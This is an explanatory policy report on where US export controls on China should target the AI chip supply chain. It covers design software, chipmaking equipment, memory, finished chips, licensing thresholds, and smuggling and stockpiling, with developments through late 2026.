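# Which Layer of the Chip Supply Chain Export Controls on China Should Target

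## What are the layers of the AI chip supply chain, and how are exports at each one controlled?

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best of them and to much of what it needs to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations. Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies have their own controls, because some of the products that China finds hardest to replace come from firms based there.

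A government can restrict exports of finished AI chips, the memory that sits beside the processor, the machines that make both, the servicing that keeps those machines running, or the software that chip designers use. These layers of the supply chain have different suppliers and different Chinese substitutes, and US law controls them in different ways.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that comes up in several of the rules below, begins as a design. Nvidia, a Californian company that owns no chip factories, uses electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out tens of billions of transistors and check the circuit before anyone makes it. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the Oregon-based EDA arm of the German group Siemens dominate the market for this software. In China, Huawei designs the main rival AI chips, the Ascend line, and Empyrean is the best-known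 local supplier of EDA software.

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC's factories, known as fabs, build the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. One machine lays down a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light, a third etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and others clean and measure the result before the cycle starts again. An advanced chip needs hundreds of these steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Machine prices range from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million, and equipment makes up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node, such as 7 nm, and smaller numbers are more advanced.

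Five companies supply most of this equipment:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, leads in lithography, the printing step. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also sells the generation before, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through a layer of water.
- Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, sell machines for deposition (adding films) and etching.
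- KLA, also American, specialises in measurement and inspection.
- Tokyo Electron, of Japan, sells machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and coating wafers with light-sensitive material.

The equipment makers rely on component suppliers such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors and lenses in ASML's machines. TSMC's Chinese counterpart, SMIC, makes 7 nm AI chips for Huawei. It does so without EUV by using multi-patterning, which builds each fine layer from several coarser exposures. The leading Chinese equipment makers are Naura, which sells a broad range of tools, and AMEC, which is strongest in etching.

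The finished wafer is cut into dies. The logic die does the arithmetic, but it needs memory close by, which other companies make. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by vertical wires called through-silicon vias. Bandwidth matters because a processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM accounts for roughly half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the world HBM market: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. China's counterpart is CXMT, which makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM stacks are built. YMTC, the other large Chinese memory firm, makes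 flash memory for storage.

Packaging combines the logic die with stacks of HBM. TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a technique it calls chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS). A finished AI chip therefore comes with HBM, but a company that wants to make AI chips has to find its own supply. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also package advanced chips, as do JCET and Tongfu in China.

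Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, then fit the packages into servers, commonly eight to a machine. The servers go to data centres. CSIS put the largest at around 100,000 Nvidia chips in late 2024. A data centre's owner can rent out computing power over the internet to users in other countries, without any hardware crossing a border. US rules did not address these rentals until November 2026.

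### The legal instruments

Each of the controls below requires the exporter to get a licence from BIS, rather than banning the export outright. BIS publishes the policy by which it will judge applications. It expects to refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but may well approve those under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore allow or block a trade by changing this policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

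The simplest instrument is the country-wide control, a licence requirement for exporting a listed item to any buyer in a country. One example is the control on advanced HBM, which BIS defined in December 2024 by memory bandwidth density, the gigabytes per second a stack can deliver divided by its area in square millimetres. CSIS puts the practical threshold at 3.3. HBM2, introduced in 2016, falls below it and may still go to China if the supplier sells it directly to an end user who does not put it into AI chips. All newer versions exceed the threshold. The control also covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so Huawei cannot lawfully use a subsidiary in Vietnam to buy memory that it cannot buy in China. The same terms apply to Macau and to all of Country Group D:5, BIS's arms-embargo list of 24 countries, including China.

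The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry, which are often all items that US export law covers. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below, and case-by-case review for the rest. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, but did not allege that they had done so. Each entry applies only to the organisation it names. The Affiliates Rule of 2025 would have extended entries to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but BIS has suspended it.

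Neither approach works well for many machines, because the same etching tool can serve a fab making 28 nm chips for cars and a fab making 7 nm chips for Huawei. CSIS calls these tools "node-agnostic", as opposed to "advanced-node" tools, which are useful only for making advanced chips. BIS controls advanced-node tools country-wide. For node-agnostic tools, it relies mainly on the Entity List and on end-use controls, which require a licence when the exporter knows the item will be put to a restricted use. An American firm may sell the etching tool to the maker of car chips, but needs a licence if it knows the tool will be used to make advanced chips. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The controls still depend heavily on the seller's diligence, because BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars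 of exports.

The restriction on US persons applies to people rather than goods. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, including by shipping or servicing equipment that is otherwise outside US jurisdiction. Within days of the rule, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which fabs the rule covered. The restriction does not apply to non-American engineers at a foreign company. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, deals with servicing by foreign firms, among other things.

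The United States also controls some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under an older principle, called *de minimis*, it has jurisdiction over a foreign product if enough of the product's value is American, usually 25%, though for some items any American content is enough. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods that contain nothing American but were made with American technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's fabs depended on American equipment. BIS can control HBM made by Samsung and SK hynix on the same ground.

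In December 2024 BIS applied the rule to chipmaking equipment. If a foreign-made machine contains even one chip, BIS treats that as a warning sign that the machine may fall under the rule, and the exporter must settle the question before shipping. This test is very wide because almost every machine contains a chip, and almost every chip is made with the help of American equipment. CSIS observes that the rule could conceivably cover all the chipmaking equipment of any company on Earth, including Chinese tools built from Chinese chips, though Washington does not expect Chinese firms in China to comply. In practice the rule targets companies in allied countries, which have something to lose by not complying. One version covers advanced-node tools going anywhere in China. A second covers a much longer list of tools going to particular fabs and companies, which BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the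 Entity List.

BIS softened this rule with an exemption for 33 countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and most of the rest of the European Union. The exemption depends on where the shipment starts, so Tokyo Electron can ship a machine to China from Japan under Japanese rules alone, but the US rule applies if it ships the same machine from a plant in Singapore. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, so the US rule covers the Korean toolmaker SEMES even when it exports from South Korea. US officials told CSIS that they meant South Korea's exclusion as an incentive for it to adopt matching controls.

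More than forty states also coordinate export controls on sensitive goods, including chipmaking equipment, through the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. IAPS points out that there is little room for new controls because the arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. This is one reason the United States has worked through its own rules and direct talks with the Netherlands and Japan.

### The rules in order of date

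- 2019: In May BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. The Trump administration also persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there.
- 2020: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei, and in December put SMIC on the Entity List.
- August 2022: BIS controlled the software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the structure that chipmakers use at the newest nodes.
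- 7 October 2022: BIS issued the first broad package. It covered advanced AI chips and computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, end uses in advanced fabs and supercomputers, and support by US persons.
- 2023: Japan in July and the Netherlands in September began to require licences of their own for advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch list included the better immersion DUV machines.
- October 2023, in force from 17 November: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip rules. The 2022 test had caught only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. BIS dropped the second condition, added a test based on performance per unit of die area, and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A companion rule updated the equipment controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's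 *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* relayed press reports that updates would follow at least once a year.
- 2 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) brought HBM under country-wide control, lengthened the equipment lists and created the two equipment versions of the foreign direct product rule. The same package put 140 organisations on the Entity List.
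- January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) obliged contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. In the same week BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It announced in May that it would not enforce it.
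- May to July 2025: BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell design software to China, then withdrew the requirement.
- September 2025 onwards: BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 30 September. In November BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put it on hold, and a year later BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause to 10 January 2027.
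- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The chips must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must meet further conditions.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the doubt to the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had moved the requirement to a different section of the code as part of that rule, Holland & Knight (2026) explain, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed along with the rest.
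- 19 November 2026: BIS extended the controls to rented computing power, in a rule that also covers chip exports to five more countries.

### What applies in December 2026

| Layer | Licence needed for any buyer in China | Licence depends on the buyer or the use |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Software for gate-all-around transistors | Other design software, for firms on the Entity List |
| Chipmaking equipment | EUV; immersion DUV at or above the level of ASML's NXT:2000i; advanced etching and deposition tools; some tools for through-silicon vias | Tools that serve both older and advanced nodes |
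| Servicing of equipment | None as such | Support by US persons for advanced fabs |
| HBM | Versions newer than HBM2 | HBM2 |
| AI chips and servers | Chips above the performance thresholds: case-by-case review up to the H200 class, presumption of denial above it | Chips for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The entry on rented computing power is the newest. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a data centre outside China could therefore lawfully rent chips to customers even if shipping them the same chips would have required a licence.

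BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening with an end-use control. Exporters need a licence for AI chips that they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

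The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also applies to chips that have already been exported, so if a data centre later starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an export regulation.

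Its other main provisions also concern chips. Exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Contract chipmakers and packagers have fewer ways to rebut the presumption of January 2025 when the chip's designer comes from a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope that rule had given the foreign direct product rule for chips.

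## What makes a layer a good place to apply controls?

A control restricts China most when few firms sell the item, when China cannot soon make its own, and when buyers cannot easily smuggle it or stock up beforehand. The control is easier to sustain if the United States needs few allies to agree and if the item has few uses outside AI. No layer does well on all five criteria.

### The criteria

When the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines in 2019, China had no other supplier. The parts inside chipmaking machines have many more suppliers. Naura, the Chinese toolmaker, has bought power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from at least nine American, European and Japanese firms, according to former US deputy national security adviser Matthew Pottinger in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. A control on vacuum systems has to cover every capable seller, because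 any seller left out will take the orders.

Having few foreign sellers matters less if China can make the item itself. Chinese firms dominate the world market for equipment that makes solar cells, but in 2023 they supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value. Gregory Allen, who makes this comparison in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, attributes the difference mainly to the far greater complexity of chipmaking tools.

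Once a replacement for such a tool works as a prototype, it can still take years to reach the speed, cost and error rate that a commercial fab needs, as Saif Khan points out in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). Khan, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, gave the example of an immersion DUV machine that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was developing, which he expected to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading tools. He also thought China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine. Chinese scientists have since reportedly built EUV prototypes, but these are most likely far from reliable, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

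Small goods are the easiest to smuggle. In autumn 2023 a Chinese student carried six Nvidia AI chips from Singapore to China in a suitcase, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in TweakTown's *There's an underground network smuggling NVIDIA AI GPUs into China*. Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland* reports that Intel used four Boeing 747s and more than 35 trucks to move one of ASML's EUV machines from Oregon to Ireland. Toolmakers also usually help install their machines, so anyone who bought a smuggled one would struggle to put it into production. Controls on design software are much easier to evade, because customers who run it on their own computers can pirate it.

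A machine's size does not prevent its misuse once it is lawfully in China. Allen suggests in a CSIS paper that Chinese firms are probably trying to make advanced chips with tools they may still buy for making older ones. Penalties have not stopped the illegal trade either. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China.

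Stockpiling is legal because the buying happens before the control takes effect, and it works better with machines than with memory. CSIS noted that Chinese firms bought massive volumes of HBM before the December 2024 control, but each stack can go into only one AI chip, whereas a machine keeps producing. An ASML manager told DHL that almost every machine ASML has ever built still works. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, and Allen infers that many of the tools were still waiting to be installed. Some materials are harder to stockpile. Khan compares photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, to printer ink because fabs use it up and have to keep buying more.

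The need for allied consent also varies by layer. Khan estimates that firms in the United States hold 96% of the market for design software, so Washington can restrict it alone. Immersion DUV machines come from ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon, so controlling them requires Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over many of these exports, but using it against an ally's wishes creates political friction. On 2 December 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", according to a Reuters report quoted by Chen (2026) in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*. Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that a Dutch minister had already complained about the bill's effect on Europe. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden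 backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers that week, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

Even allies willing to cooperate can leave gaps in the controls. Kilcrease (2025) notes in *Choking on Export Controls?* that Japan and the Netherlands never copied the US rule restricting its citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs. Rules that bind only one country can also push production abroad. CSIS calculated that the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times US exports of such equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The ratio rose because the companies were shipping more of their machines from other countries. They have been expanding plants in Singapore and Malaysia.

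HBM and chipmaking equipment differ most in their uses outside AI. Demand for HBM from the AI industry is so high that memory makers have moved production away from ordinary DRAM, whose cost rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Chipmaking equipment, as IAPS points out, is used to make all modern electronics, so a control on it can hurt carmakers and phone companies as well as AI developers.

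Governments can limit this harm by restricting only the tools for chips below a certain node, but a narrower control also achieves less. Khan estimated in 2021 that if China lost the tools for 45 nm and below, the chips it could still make would be about 25 times as costly as 5 nm chips for the same work. Foreign toolmakers would lose a Chinese market that he projected at $9.6 billion for that year. With a 16 nm threshold, he estimated that the chips would be about five times as costly and the lost market would be $1.1 billion.

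### The case for controlling equipment first

Khan and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn made the case for equipment in 2020. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chipmaking equipment. He saw little point in restricting general-purpose AI software, since companies were publishing it for anyone to use. He put equipment first, and thought that broad controls on chips would backfire if they came before it. The reasoning runs as follows:

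1. Advanced AI needs advanced chips, which China imports.
2. If other governments block those imports, Chinese buyers will order from Chinese chipmakers instead.
3. Chinese chipmakers can learn to fill the orders as long as they can buy foreign tools.
4. Without foreign tools they cannot, because China makes few of its own and none good enough for the most advanced fabs.
5. Controls on chips therefore last only as long as controls on tools, and the tools should come first.

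Flynn supports the second and third steps with the example of China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After US export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors, China used a locally designed processor for TaihuLight. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it held the title for two years. Intel lost the income, and Chinese designers gained money and experience. Flynn adds that the Chinese processors may have been made with imported manufacturing equipment. The case shows that China could replace one chip for one prestigious project, which is easier than supplying a whole industry.

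For the fourth step, Khan and Flynn (2020) relied on market shares in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the equipment market, while China produced about 2% of the world's equipment. They estimated that a strict control at 45 nm and below would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Measured by transistors produced, which gives more weight to advanced chips, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

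These estimates assume that the machines already in China would wear out and that Chinese engineers could not maintain them. Khan and Flynn cite Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that came under US export controls in 2018. American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their support staff at once, and the company halted production. But Fujian Jinhua was still starting up its new fab, the stage when a chipmaker depends most on its suppliers' engineers, so an established fab might keep running for longer.

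Khan used this argument to rank controls in a 2021 paper. He recommended that governments first restrict what fabs need, above all EUV and immersion DUV machines, and restrict software and licensed designs for Chinese chip designers only if that failed. Once China depended on imported chips, governments should deny them to its military and to human rights abusers but keep selling them for peaceful commercial use. The equipment controls were thus meant to keep China dependent on imports. They do not reduce its computing power while it can still buy chips abroad, but they give other governments the option of reducing it later.

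In October 2022 the United States restricted chipmaking tools and chips together, for both commercial and military buyers. It is now less clear that selling chips to China would hold back Chinese chipmakers. After Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

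### Whether chokepoints last

A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that has few suppliers and is hard to replace. In the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums, who traces the idea to Khan and Flynn, argues that policymakers built on it without testing it or defining it clearly. He writes that managers in the industry see chipmaking as applied science, in which there is more than one way to get a result and no secret protects a leader for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined chips as a permanent chokepoint.

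Baums's more serious charge is that controls create the rivals they are meant to prevent. China had subsidised its chip industry for years with poor results, partly because of corruption and partly because Chinese companies preferred better, cheaper foreign products. When the controls took that choice away, struggling Chinese suppliers gained large customers with an urgent reason to help them improve. According to American Affairs, Huawei is now at the centre of a network of roughly two thousand companies, along with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography.

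Newer figures lend him some support. Chinese toolmakers held 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, CSIS reports. These gains probably came mostly from equipment for older nodes. Stockpiling may also explain some of the rise, since fabs that bought foreign machines early would need fewer later.

Allen disputes that the controls caused this drive. China's plans for self-sufficiency in chips go back at least to 2006, and in 2015 the government set targets for domestic equipment, including a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells without any US export controls on the equipment for making them. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to it, the memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people, some from its suppliers, to work on removing American technology. Allen accepts that US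 restrictions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 made Chinese leaders more determined. But he points out that wanting a domestic industry doesn't make China able to build one, and that the later controls cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

His data on research spending fit this account but do not prove it. Spending at eight listed Chinese equipment firms grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The sample leaves out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where a secret or state-backed push in lithography would most likely show up.

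A better reply to Baums is that delay is valuable in itself, whoever is right about causes. Pottinger argues this while conceding that export controls tend to delay an adversary rather than deny it a technology. Controls might help China outgrow its need for foreign tools sooner, yet still leave it short of computing power until then. A government that expects the years before then to be decisive for AI will accept a stronger Chinese industry later, while one that expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about that industry.

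China's current lag does not show how long export controls have delayed it, because China was already behind. In January 2021, before the broad controls, Khan put Chinese logic manufacturing six years behind. CEIAS puts it three to five years behind TSMC, and Chinese memory three to four years behind the leaders. The two logic estimates may measure the gap differently, but they give no sign that it has widened.

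Nobody can observe how China would have progressed without controls, so the nearest substitute is to compare kinds of equipment. Baums's case is stronger if, among tools of similar difficulty, Chinese firms have advanced faster where controls are strict than where they are loose. In 2024, a Bernstein Research review that Allen cites found that the complexity of a market segment predicted China's progress better than the controls did. Baums's case would also be stronger if China made large numbers of competitive AI chips on Chinese tools within a few years. Continued dependence on foreign machines and a widening gap in computing power would favour the case for delay.

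### The layers side by side

The table lists the structural facts for each layer. For software, equipment and AI chips, the partner countries come from Khan's 2021 list of the smallest groups of countries that could make a control work.

| Layer | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese supplier or developer | Smuggling and stockpiling | Countries needed | Uses outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
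| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens's US-based arm | Empyrean | Files, easy to copy | United States | All chip design |
| EUV machines | ASML | Prototypes only | Several cargo aircraft each; lasts for decades | Netherlands | Other leading-edge chips, such as those in phones |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | SMEE | Large machines; last for decades | Netherlands, Japan | Most chips at 45 nm and below |
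| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | Large machines; last for years | United States and Japan, with others for some tools | Nearly all electronics |
| Servicing | The toolmakers | Fabs' own engineers | Spare parts can be stored, labour cannot | Same as for the machine | Same as for the machine |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | Small; each stack goes into one chip | South Korea, United States | Few |
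| AI chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | Huawei (design), SMIC (manufacture) | Fit in a suitcase; usable for years | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Supercomputing |

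## What do controls on finished AI chips achieve?

Controls on finished chips directly limit how much computing power Chinese AI developers can buy. The largest models now train on tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), and developers need more for research and for serving customers. Carnegie cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. US controls have kept legal purchases of the best chips far below that. But BIS has repeatedly had to revise its thresholds, and large numbers of chips have reached Chinese companies by other routes.

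### How the thresholds work

In October 2022 BIS required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the data-transfer condition because developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly have to share results.

BIS now calls the first measure total processing performance (TPP):

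TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is why the formula includes a factor of two. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H200 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same. When a chip's scores differ across bit lengths, the highest one counts. The formula excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

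Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. Its existing A100 needed a licence because it scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 calculated just as fast but needed no licence, because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the newer H100, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia had slowed its connections too, so it needed no licence either. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that manufacturers could understate the connection speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. CSIS also thinks BIS underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

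A year later BIS dropped the connection test. It required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for any with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. For the H200 that is about 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Without the density test, a company could divide a powerful design into several small chips that each scored below 4,800. BIS also added a lower band for less powerful chips, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

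Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia still did so again with the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, just under both thresholds of the lower band. The H20 also kept very fast memory, which made it good at inference (running a model after training).

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
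|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### Legal sales

The H20 sold in large numbers. In mid-2024 SemiAnalysis projected that Nvidia would deliver more than a million of them to China that year. Measured by TPP, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H200s, although this understates their value for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

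The H200 is a much stronger chip. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia had to bring the H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to America first. There, an independent laboratory tested samples and the government charged a 25% tariff. Exporters may send China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as they ship to customers in the United States.

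The limit still allows a lot of chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts it at about 890,000, and the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts it at up to one million. The limit also rises as American customers buy more, at first by 150,000 chips a quarter, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*.

IAPS calculates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, which implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H200s. IAPS also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese factories can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 H200s a year, so the increase is probably measured against new supply rather than every chip already in China. The chips would still matter a great deal to a single developer. IAPS estimates that with 280,000 of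 them, the Chinese company DeepSeek would match the computing power that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026.

BIS also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised access to the chips. IAPS doubts that anyone can check compliance once the chips are in China, where a buyer could move them or let others use them without the exporter knowing. It cites dozens of tenders in which the Chinese military sought tools built on DeepSeek's models.

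Beijing stopped most of the chips that Washington had approved for sale. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was reluctant to rely more on US technology, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing's import policy is keeping these chips out of mainland data centres.

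On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or had not yet recorded them.

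### Smuggling

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chips carried in suitcases are a minor part of this. CSIS cites investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, some of them for complete servers.

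The largest known case under investigation involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, its former head, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, her ties to Jensen Huang made possible more than $7 billion of sales to China. At roughly $35,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy 200,000 chips. But Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so these totals may include chips that never entered China.

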